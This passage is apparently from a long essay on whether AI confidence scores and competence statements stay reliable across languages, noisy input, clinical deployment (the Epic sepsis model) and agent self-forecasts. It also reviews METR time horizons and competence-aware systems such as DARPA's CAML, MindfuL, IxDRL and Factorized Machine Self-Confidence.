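An operator could learn more from a breakdown of the results than from the averages. All eight models built on Qwen3.8, an open-weight language model, lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Results varied just as much by task. The models could identify the topic of a text almost as well in other languages as in English, but their accuracy in recognising toxic language fell by 37 points on human-translated Swahili. It would be useful for an operator to know that a model is suitable for sorting Swahili texts by topic but not for moderating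 them, which an average score can't show.

Test data can also make a new language look easier than it is. Du and colleagues tested models on the same items translated by humans and by a language model, and accuracy was higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. In Tamil reading comprehension, the gap with English shrank from 15.3 to 6.2 points. A developer who translates an English test set by machine may therefore overstate how well a model handles what real users write.

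The problem also affects models that judge video. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a model to watch a robot attempt a task and give the probability that it succeeded. The model builds on the open model JEV-27B-VL and is separate from TypeSafe's Jev. Its ECE was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot, but 0.148 on 459 attempts from laboratories and robot set-ups that were not in its robot training data.

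Chen's model also became worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the new settings, with the AUROC falling from 0.993 to 0.890. Its probabilities there were often too low, so a robot's owner might have discarded good attempts as failures. The model's scores became less reliable even though it judged attempts that had already finished, which is much easier than deciding beforehand whether the robot would cope with a new laboratory.

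### Typing errors

Brom also tested careless typing, which is harder to notice than a change of language or laboratory. One set of changes introduced typing errors into 5%, 10% or 20% of the words. Another combined typing errors with missing accents, missing punctuation and lower-case letters, and a third swapped neighbouring words.

Typing errors and the combined changes reduced Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average. But thresholds chosen on clean text left little room for any loss, and accuracy fell below the promised 95% in 9 of the 12 conditions that involved typing errors. A version of Laya that Brom had trained on voice requests lost more accuracy and fell below its promised level in 11 of the 12. Swapping neighbouring words or removing punctuation made almost no difference on this task.

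These results concern accuracy and thresholds, so they don't establish that calibration held. They do show that a threshold can be sensitive to whether the text is clean. A competence statement would therefore have to list "clean text" as a condition, which most developers probably wouldn't think to do until they had seen a test like this one.

Brom also searched for the most damaging errors in each request. A single well-chosen typing error changed the answer of the trained version of Laya on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Its scores did not indicate a problem, as the median score of the answers that changed, over the whole search, was 0.9999. In one English example, leaving an "e" out of "temperature" made the model treat a question about the weather as a request for music. Ordinary users will rarely make the worst possible error, and calibration does not guarantee that an answer will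 stay the same after one. But someone could easily take 0.9999 to mean that the answer is robust, when it describes how often such answers are right on clean text.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case from actual use is a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, offers a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the original version when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

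A study of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUROC at Michigan was 0.63. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alarms were for patients who had sepsis.

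The case Wong and colleagues studied shows what can happen when hospitals adopt a score before anyone has published a thorough check of it in a hospital like theirs. It can't prove that a calibrated score misleads, because the study found that the score was poorly calibrated.

Later work suggests that recalibration would not have solved the main problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUROC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did little better than chance on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test when sepsis is suspected.

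Part of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from signs in the record that doctors were already worried. Recognising sepsis that a doctor already suspects is a different variant of the task from warning a doctor who doesn't suspect it, and only the warning saves much time. Adjusting the probabilities to match the rate of sepsis would not have changed how the model ranked the patients.

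Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This training goes further than recalibration because it can change which patients the model ranks highest. The studies above cover the original version, so they do not show how well the new one works.

### Recalibrating in each new setting

Defenders of confidence scores can reply that people should recalibrate the model wherever they use it. Recalibration takes little computation. Temperature scaling, the most common method, adjusts one number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Platt scaling adjusts two numbers, so it can also move all the probabilities up or down.

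Recalibrating a model on data from the new conditions often reduces its calibration error. Brom fitted a temperature to Laya for each of the four new kinds of text and brought its ECE down to between 0.006 and 0.048. Du and colleagues did the same for each language with 500 labelled items, and the ECE fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. New thresholds chosen with few labels also came close to the target of 95% accuracy on accepted answers. Accuracy was 93.7% with 50 labelled items in each language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

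A correction fitted in one setting can sometimes work in another. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a correction with two parameters to 2,257 search results from 2019 and applied it to results from 2021, which came from a newer collection of documents. Jev's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.100. But in four other collections, the same correction raised its average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206. Those collections also counted passages with a lower relevance grade as relevant, which may explain part of the increase. Similarly, applying the temperature that suited English to other languages made the scores too low in tests by Du and colleagues.

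Each new setting may need its own labels, and someone has to use the system there, or at least collect realistic cases, before the scores are reliable. This is usually manageable for a pilot project, but less so for a rare disease or for a drone that will fly over a new kind of terrain tomorrow.

Even when resetting a model's confidence thresholds restores its accuracy, the operator learns only how weak the model is. When Du and colleagues reset the thresholds to restore 95% accuracy, the share of answers the models could give without review fell from 85% in English to 73% on average and 60% in Tamil. The untrained multilingual version of Laya is a more extreme case. Brom set its thresholds separately for each locale, using a cautious test that allows for sampling error. With these thresholds, the model met the 95% target in 35 of 51 locales, but in the median locale it answered only 45 of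 every 1,000 requests by itself.

No confidence threshold could guarantee 90% accuracy on political claims. The models had to choose among six ratings of truthfulness after reading only the claim, and even their most confident answers were wrong too often. Brom notes that the text of a claim may not contain enough information to determine its rating. When the models had only two ratings to choose from, one for the false side of the scale and one for the true side, they were right on 95% to 97% of their 100 most confident answers. Recalibrating the scores for the six-rating question could not have shown that the models could do this easier task.

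A local sample can also share a flaw with the model's training data. Brom trained Laya to tell fake Portuguese news from real news, and it reached 98% accuracy on articles from the same source, where its thresholds also performed as stated. But removing punctuation alone reduced its accuracy by 34 percentage points, because the fake articles had more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and the model had learned to rely on them. Recalibrating on more articles from that source would have shown no problem, but Brom found the weakness by deliberately changing the input.

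Finally, a setting may not stay the same for long enough. Brom simulated streams of 9,000 voice requests that changed partway through. In one, requests about new topics began to arrive, and in another, two pairs of labels swapped meanings. For the requests after the change, the table gives the share of 500-request periods in which fewer than 95% of the accepted answers were correct.

| Response | New topics | Swapped labels |
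|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain after every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Recalibrate continually | 57% | 38% |
| Recalibrate, discounting old results faster | 26% | 22% |
| Choose a new threshold in every period | 37% | 21% |

Recalibration helped a great deal, more than retraining did. But even with the better methods, the promise failed in at least a fifth of the periods. Choosing a new threshold each time also required people to label 302 of every 1,000 requests in the first stream and 572 in the second, which left rather little of the work automated. In a third stream, the language changed from Portuguese to English. This hardly affected the model's accuracy, and the promise held in nearly every period without intervention.

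Local recalibration is worth doing where labels are cheap, the setting is stable and the model is accurate enough to be useful. Developers can also use the same labelled cases to measure accuracy for a competence statement, if they record the language, topic and source of each case.

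## Asking language-model agents whether they will succeed

The scores tested so far rate an answer that the model has already chosen. A language-model agent, which works through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results, can forecast whether it will complete a task before starting it. This forecast is the closest that any confidence score comes to a statement of competence, because it covers a whole task and is available before the operator has committed anything. In tests so far, agents have predicted success far too often.

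### Forecasts before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them try. They switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task while forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to the others. Overconfidence shrank steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

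Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found the same bias in newer models. They described command-line tasks, such as configuring a system, and asked each model to forecast its success before it took any action. On 100 easier tasks, GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On 89 harder tasks, the errors were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

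On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may forecast their own success better.

### What overconfidence costs

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts led to good decisions. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if it solved the task and lost a dollar if it failed, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and ran 512 of these sequences. Accepting or refusing every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its results perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

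The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts and some aversion to risk, but the forecasts were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its forecasts after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of what it was offered, and its profit rose. It was turning down more of the tasks it thought it was less likely to solve, though it had not become better at telling which ones it could solve.

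Calibration would have increased earnings here. Suppose an agent solves 70% of one kind of task and 30% of another, equally common kind, but forecasts 90% and 60%. Both forecasts are above 50%, so it accepts every contract and earns nothing on average. Correcting the forecasts to 70% and 30% leaves the ranking of the tasks unchanged, but the agent now refuses the second kind and earns an average of 20 cents per contract offered.

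### During and after the attempt

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that agents' forecasts of their own success did not reliably improve during a task, even though agents learn a lot about a task while working on it. Ten models worked on 499 repairs to real software and gave a new forecast after every action, such as opening a file or running a test. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The final estimate, made after submitting the work, separated successes from failures significantly better than the first forecast for only four of the ten models.

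Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs, which required changes to 107 lines of code on average. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success either before the attempt, when it could read the existing code but not run it, or afterwards, when it could see the proposed solution. In another version, it had to search the solution for bugs before giving its estimate.

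| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

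Gemini solved only 22% of the tasks. It had forecast 99%, and its estimate after seeing the solutions was closer, at 77%. All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures when they had seen the solution, perhaps because wrong code can look plausible. With only 100 tasks, however, these differences could be due to chance.

Searching for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but in GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. Recalibration with Platt scaling worked much better, reducing the ECE of the ordinary estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. The recalibrated estimates are almost perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC is only 0.58, so they provide little information beyond the overall success rate of 35%.

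Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed. Asking several models didn't help either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the work would succeed, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

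### Training a model to delegate

Training can improve a model's judgement of what it can do. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and OLMo2 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to read a problem and choose whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They had the model attempt each problem five times, and counted "solve" as the right choice if it got at least one answer correct in mathematics, or at least three in multiple-choice science, where guessing is easier.

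The same network judges the problem and solves it, so training it to judge its own ability may damage that ability. Models fine-tuned simply to output the right choice kept, on average, only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which let the model reason in writing and then rewarded a correct choice, preserved performance almost completely. It also raised the macro-F1 of Qwen3-4B's choices in mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80.

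A model can choose "solve" at the right rate and still choose it for the wrong problems. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had chosen "solve" every time.

The models trained by reinforcement learning seem to have learned something about their own abilities, as well as which problems are hard in general. Yang and colleagues tested two of them on 722 programming problems, although the models had learned when to delegate using only mathematics or science problems. Each model's choices followed its own success rate more closely than that of another model, OLMoE. The choices were also better than a rule that delegated the problems OLMoE failed most often, but only by 0.05 to 0.06 in macro-F1.

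When an agent only chooses between solving a task and delegating it, operators cannot set their own threshold. The choice also depends on how success is defined. In mathematics, "solve" means that at least one of five answers is likely to be right, which gives little assurance to someone who will use the first.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A single AUROC mixes two abilities that may make an agent's forecasts good. One is telling hard tasks from easy ones, which helps an operator decide what to delegate. The other is telling a failing attempt from a succeeding one at the same task, which helps the operator decide when to stop the agent and start again.

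Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At every step, the agent stated how confident it was that it would eventually succeed. During training it made six attempts at each task. The reward for each step was 1 minus the Brier score of its stated confidence, measured against the outcome of the whole attempt. Hathidara trained four versions of the agent, each with a slightly different addition to this reward or a different weighting of it.

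Over the first three steps, the untrained agent was already good at telling hard tasks from easy ones, with an AUROC of 0.825. It was much worse at telling apart attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.606. Training raised the between-task AUROC to between 0.848 and 0.897, although the gain was statistically clear in only one version. The within-task AUROC ended up between 0.585 and 0.661, with no clear change. The within-task comparisons rest on very few tasks, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

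The clearest gain in discrimination was that the agent recognised hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before the game had given any feedback on its actions, the AUROC across all tasks and attempts rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of this came from learning the base rate. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

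In a second game, TextWorld, training did help the agent tell attempts at the same task apart. The AUROC for this rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole attempt.

Counting steps also predicts failure well, because failing attempts tend to go on longer. Across all steps in ALFWorld, a rule that simply lowered its score at each step ranked attempts at least as well as every trained version of the agent, but in the first three steps it did no better than chance. A high AUROC over a whole attempt may therefore be weak evidence of an agent's foresight.

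### What a perfect forecast would leave out

If training eventually produces an agent whose forecasts are perfectly calibrated and rank tasks well, those forecasts may be enough for someone who only has to accept or refuse each task. But an operator who wants to improve the odds of success needs to know why a forecast is low. In one case described by Kaddour and colleagues, an agent forecast a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was that it might not know the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser, which someone could have looked up.

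Agents can give reasons for their estimates, and some of those reasons are useful, but calibration tests check only the estimates. When another copy of the model reviewed the solution to the same task, it raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the solution failed.

A forecast for one task also doesn't show how far the agent's competence extends. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance of cleaning up 50 customer records might or might not manage 5,000, or 50 records in Welsh. The operator can ask for forecasts on those variants too, which takes little work because the agent doesn't have to attempt the tasks. Someone could collect forecasts for a few hundred invented tasks, compare the averages under different conditions, and draft a competence statement.

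Yang and colleagues did something similar with Omni-MATH, a set of problems rated by difficulty. Their trained Qwen3-4B chose to solve 90.7% of problems in the easiest range and 5.8% in the hardest. This boundary could be described only because the problems already had ratings, and real attempts would still have to confirm it.

Other decisions concern tasks that nobody has described yet. A manager choosing which department should get the agent next year knows roughly what kinds of work each department does, but has no list of tasks to show the agent. The manager needs a rule that links kinds of work to expected performance.

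### Profiles made by outside evaluators

Evaluators outside the model can try to supply such a rule, but the simplest one, that a model is safe on anything people find easy, has failed in testing. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions of varying difficulty in subjects including addition, anagrams, geography and science. The models did better on questions that people found easier, but even the larger and more extensively trained ones had no range of easy questions free of errors. Those models were also less likely than earlier ones to avoid a question, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

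Today's models would get far more of these questions right, and the study can't show whether those models have a safe range. It also tested only single questions, not long tasks or tool use.

A later approach replaces the single scale of difficulty with many. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular subject. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers profiled 15 language models. The ratings predicted success on individual questions, and on unfamiliar tasks they predicted it better than methods that worked directly from the text.

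This is close to a rule for tasks not yet posed, since a manager could rate a typical task from each department. But the ratings describe only the question, so the profile leaves out conditions of use, such as which tools the model has or how many steps it must complete without help.

The evaluation organisation METR studies longer work and describes each agent by a single number, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and the average time of the successful ones becomes the task's length. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

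P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work by itself.

Leading models had horizons of about 50 minutes in March 2025, and these have grown quickly since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's earlier plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A competence statement based on a horizon would therefore need a date and the model's name,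 and could be obsolete within months.

A statement of competence would also need to include the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its estimates of how long the tasks take humans are closer to the times a new employee would need than to those of someone who already knows the project.

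The November update also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and neither result could be inferred from a long time horizon on checkable tasks.

Time-horizon estimates are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an earlier estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test then had few very long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed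 by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves, which are what an operator needs.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

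Even for the right kind of task at the right length, a 50% success rate can average over tasks an agent always solves and tasks it never solves. METR's example is an agent based on GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which tasks belong to which third. If an agent could tell hard tasks from easy ones, its own forecasts would help sort them and could make the outside profile more useful.

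## Systems built to state their own competence

An agent's forecast of its own success covers one task at a time. Engineers have also built software that describes how well a machine performs across a whole class of situations, such as how well a vehicle avoids obstacles in rain. The software observes or simulates many runs of the machine, sorts the results by condition and reports what to expect in each. Most of these prototypes have run only in simulators, and nearly all the published results come from the teams that built them.

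### DARPA's programme

The CAML programme paid four companies to attempt this. DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* describes the goal as a system that can assess its own competence and strategy for a task and express both in terms people understand. The agency argued that users could no longer rely on conventional testing to predict how well a learning system would work, because the systems and their surroundings had become too complex. It divided the work into four technical areas:

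1. Experience: the system discovers the conditions it meets in operation and keeps a memory of them.
2. Strategies: it summarises its behaviour as general patterns and works out what each pattern depends on. A self-driving car might learn that it drives slowly on dirt roads.
3. Competency statements: it combines its experience and strategies into a readable description of what it will do and how well.
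4. Demonstrations: the developers show that the statements are useful on military equipment.

An operator could use such statements to answer Zhou's three questions about when to trust a machine, when to supervise it and which one to choose.

In September and October 2019, DARPA awarded contracts to Raytheon BBN ($6 million), Teledyne Scientific & Imaging ($5.4 million), BAE Systems ($4.9 million) and SRI International ($4.7 million). DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations, and now lists the programme as complete. BAE Systems has published scores for its software, and SRI has published research on the same problem. Searches of the main preprint server for machine learning found no results from Raytheon BBN or Teledyne, though either may have published elsewhere.

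### MindfuL

BAE Systems developed MindfuL, a separate program that audits a learning system, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust in machine learning* (2020) gives two examples of the statements the program was meant to produce. In one, the system has made 1,000 runs in sunny, dry surroundings with more than 99% accuracy. In the other, it has "only navigated obstacles in rain 100 times with 80 percent accuracy", and the statement ends with "manual override recommended".

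These sentences contain most of what an operator needs: a task, a condition, a number of runs, a success rate and a recommended action. But they come from a press release about what the software would do, so the percentages are illustrations, like those in DARPA's story of the two self-driving cars. The version BAE Systems delivered in 2020 was built for a simpler task, detecting when a system had entered an environment it was not trained for.

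By 2022, Planer and Sierchio had used MindfuL to audit a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving vehicle. The vehicle must manoeuvre when an obstacle is within 8 metres. They generated 80,000 images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

MindfuL used a topic model to find the conditions. Topic models are usually applied to documents. They identify topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, and represent each document as a mixture of them. Here the model represented each image as a mixture of learned conditions, one of which might correspond to darkness.

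MindfuL also recorded which parts of the network each image activated and grouped similar patterns into what Planer and Sierchio call strategies. They trained the topic model with information about strategies and performance, which made the conditions it found much more useful. Finally, they trained further models to predict the network's strategy and performance from the conditions alone.

Each "strategy" is only a cluster of activation patterns, but the clusters can provide a warning even if nobody knows what the network does differently in each one. Suppose the network normally uses strategy 1 in the dark, and strategy 8 has only ever appeared in sunshine. If the network uses strategy 8 on a dark road, it is probably processing the image inappropriately. A monitor can detect this even when the network's own confidence score is high.

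MindfuL learned about competence by measuring the network's performance on the training images. Neural networks usually do better on images they have already seen, so its estimates of competence could be too optimistic for new ones.

### Four measures

DARPA asked the developers to propose ways of checking competence statements. Planer and Sierchio report their results, from the second year of the programme, under four headings:

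| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well the software identifies the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | How often it correctly predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution over strategies |
| Fidelity | How often performance falls within the range predicted for the conditions | 80% for a summary, 99% with the full learned conditions |
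| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | No figure |

Coverage is easier to measure in a simulator than on a road because developers know which conditions, such as rain and darkness, they have simulated. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a real vehicle. The perfect score for correctness should also be read with caution, since a prediction that allows for several strategies is easier to satisfy than one that names a single strategy. The paper does not explain how these predictions were scored.

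Fidelity depends on how wide the predicted ranges are. A forecast that the distance error will lie between 0 and 100 metres would almost never be wrong, but it would be too wide to be useful. Planer and Sierchio based this measure on the Brier score but do not explain how they turned it into a percentage.

Reliability matters most to an operator because it concerns whether the machine does its job, not just whether the description of it is accurate. The paper gives a rule for intervening but reports no result from applying it. As printed, the rule is to suggest an alternative when the network's chance of failure exceeds 99%. This is presumably an error, because an operator who requires 99% success needs a warning once the chance of failure passes 1%.

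### Readability and accuracy

MindfuL's statements were less accurate when they were short enough for a person to read. Its fidelity score was 80% when it had to summarise performance over a few combinations of conditions, and 99% when it could use the full mixture of conditions for each image.

A one-line summary might predict that distance estimates will be off by less than a metre in rain. Say this is true for 80 of 100 rainy images, and the other 20 all combine rain with dusk. A second line about rain at dusk would correct the summary, but the number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024. MindfuL's conditions are even harder to list, because an image can contain any proportion of each.

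Calibrated scores have the same averaging problem, in the form of grouping loss. Describing performance in words doesn't remove the averaging, but it does show the operator what the average covers.

The loss of accuracy may matter less in practice than it appears to, because people and software need different versions. Someone planning tomorrow's mission has a forecast of rain but no images, so they couldn't use the full conditions even if they were readable. Once the vehicle is moving, software can calculate the full mixture for every image and needs no summary. Printing the 99% beside the one-line statement would be a mistake, because that statement scored only 80%. This gap was measured on one network in one simulated world, so it could be quite different elsewhere.

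### Conditions found from behaviour

Researchers at SRI started from the machine's behaviour instead of its input. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) describes a toolkit for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The toolkit extends the approach proposed in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022).

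The toolkit runs a trained agent many times from different starting points and rates each step on up to seven scales from −1 to 1. One scale tracks how quickly the agent is moving towards or away from its goal. Another compares the rewards the agent expected with those it received, so an unusual value can alert a person to something unexpected.

A third scale is called confidence, but it is not a confidence score in the usual sense. It measures how decisively the agent chooses:

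Confidence = 1 − 2J

J is 0 when the agent puts all its probability on one action and 1 when it gives every action the same probability. An agent that is certain to turn left has a J of 0 and a confidence of 1, even if the road on the left ends at a cliff. Low confidence is a reasonable cue to offer help or more training, but high confidence doesn't measure the agent's chance of success.

The toolkit then groups runs with similar patterns, and developers can look for what the runs in each group have in common. Sequeira and Gervasio tested this on a simulated hopping robot, the Atari game Breakout and a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. They report that the groups revealed distinct challenges within each task and conditions that affected the agent's competence.

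The toolkit can uncover conditions that nobody thought to list, which is an advantage over testing only "rain" and "dry". But it is designed to look beyond external measures of performance. To turn one of its groups into a competence statement, someone would have to name the condition and measure the agent's success rate in it.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen and colleagues developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that assesses the parts of a machine's planning separately. It is designed mainly for Markov decision processes, which are models made up of possible states, possible actions, the probability of each action leading to each new state, and rewards. For the doughnut truck, the state consists of the positions of the truck and the motorcycle gang, and the actions are moves on the road network. An algorithm called a solver uses the model to produce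 a policy, which specifies an action for each state.

The framework has five factors, each of which could make the truck less competent than it appears:

| Factor | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system understand what the user wants? | The rewards favour speed, but the dispatcher cares more about safety |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the real world? | The truck moves less predictably than the model assumes |
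| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this task? | The computer has too little time to find a good route |
| Expected outcome assessment | Is the policy likely to produce acceptable results? | Every route passes close to the gang |
| Historical performance and experience | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest? | The truck has often failed on this road network |

The paper works out detailed calculations only for solver quality and outcome assessment. The other three factors are harder because they require judging the model itself, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no method for checking that a model includes everything a user cares about. Experience could fill some gaps. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up long chases and wait in ambush where escape is difficult. The designers' model would not include this tactic, but another delivery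 company might already have encountered it.

### Outcome assessment, step by step

The assessment starts with an outcome z, such as total reward, for which higher values are better. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable value, z\*. The system then simulates the task many times with its own model and policy, and calculates two averages over all the runs:

UPM = average of max(z − z\*, 0)

LPM = average of max(z\* − z, 0)

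The UPM, or upper partial moment, is the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, with runs below it counting as zero. The LPM, or lower partial moment, is the average shortfall, with runs above the standard counting as zero. In its simplest form, the outcome assessment is

I = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The result is 1 if every run exceeds the standard, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance.

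Suppose the standard is 0 and the outcome is equally likely to be 25 or −5. The UPM is 12.5 and the LPM is 2.5, so the assessment is (12.5 − 2.5)/(12.5 + 2.5), or about 0.67. The chance of meeting the standard is only 50%, but the assessment is higher than that would suggest because the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

Reading 0.67 as a probability would badly mislead an operator. Very different risks can also produce the same number. A 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 38 gives an assessment of 0.67, but an operator who could not tolerate a loss of 38 would want to know about that risk. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest reducing it by using other versions of the measure or trying several standards.

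One version counts only whether each run meets the standard, not by how much. If P is the probability of success, the formula reduces to 2P − 1, so an 80% chance of success gives 0.6. The assessment in this version is therefore an ordinary probability on a different scale.

In the truck example, reaching the destination earns 1,000 points and each step subtracts 100. A standard of zero points therefore requires the truck to arrive within about ten steps without being caught by the gang. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs on a typical road network. The gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of them, and the assessment was negative. The truck was following the best policy for its model, so the problem was the difficulty of the task.

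The assessment was −1 in a network where capture was unavoidable, higher but still low in one with a few ways through, and much higher in one with several escape routes. A dispatcher could use results like these to cancel a delivery or choose a different starting point.

### When the planner is the problem

A score of −1 can result from poor planning even when the task is possible. When Israelsen and colleagues stopped the solver too early on the network with several escape routes, every simulated run fell below the standard. The assessment correctly predicted failure, but only the solver quality factor could show that better planning might prevent it.

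The solver quality score compares the truck's planner with a slower, more thorough one that the researchers trust. Each planner produces a range of possible rewards, and the score depends on how far apart the two ranges are and which is better. A score of 1 means the planners are about equally good, 0 means the truck's planner is much worse, and 2 means it is much better. The thorough planner is usually too slow to run on the truck, so the researchers ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict how well it would do on others.

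In a direct comparison on a network of 13 intersections, planners with a search depth of 6 to 10 moves did about as well as the trusted planner, which had a depth of 9. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted planner had a depth of 25. Only planners with depths of 22 and 28 came close, and those with depths of 7 and 10 did very badly. A competence statement for one of these planners would have to include the size of the road network.

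Looking further ahead did not always help. On the larger network, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, higher than those with depths of 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the planners with moderate depths detected enough danger to make the truck hesitate, and it lost points while it waited.

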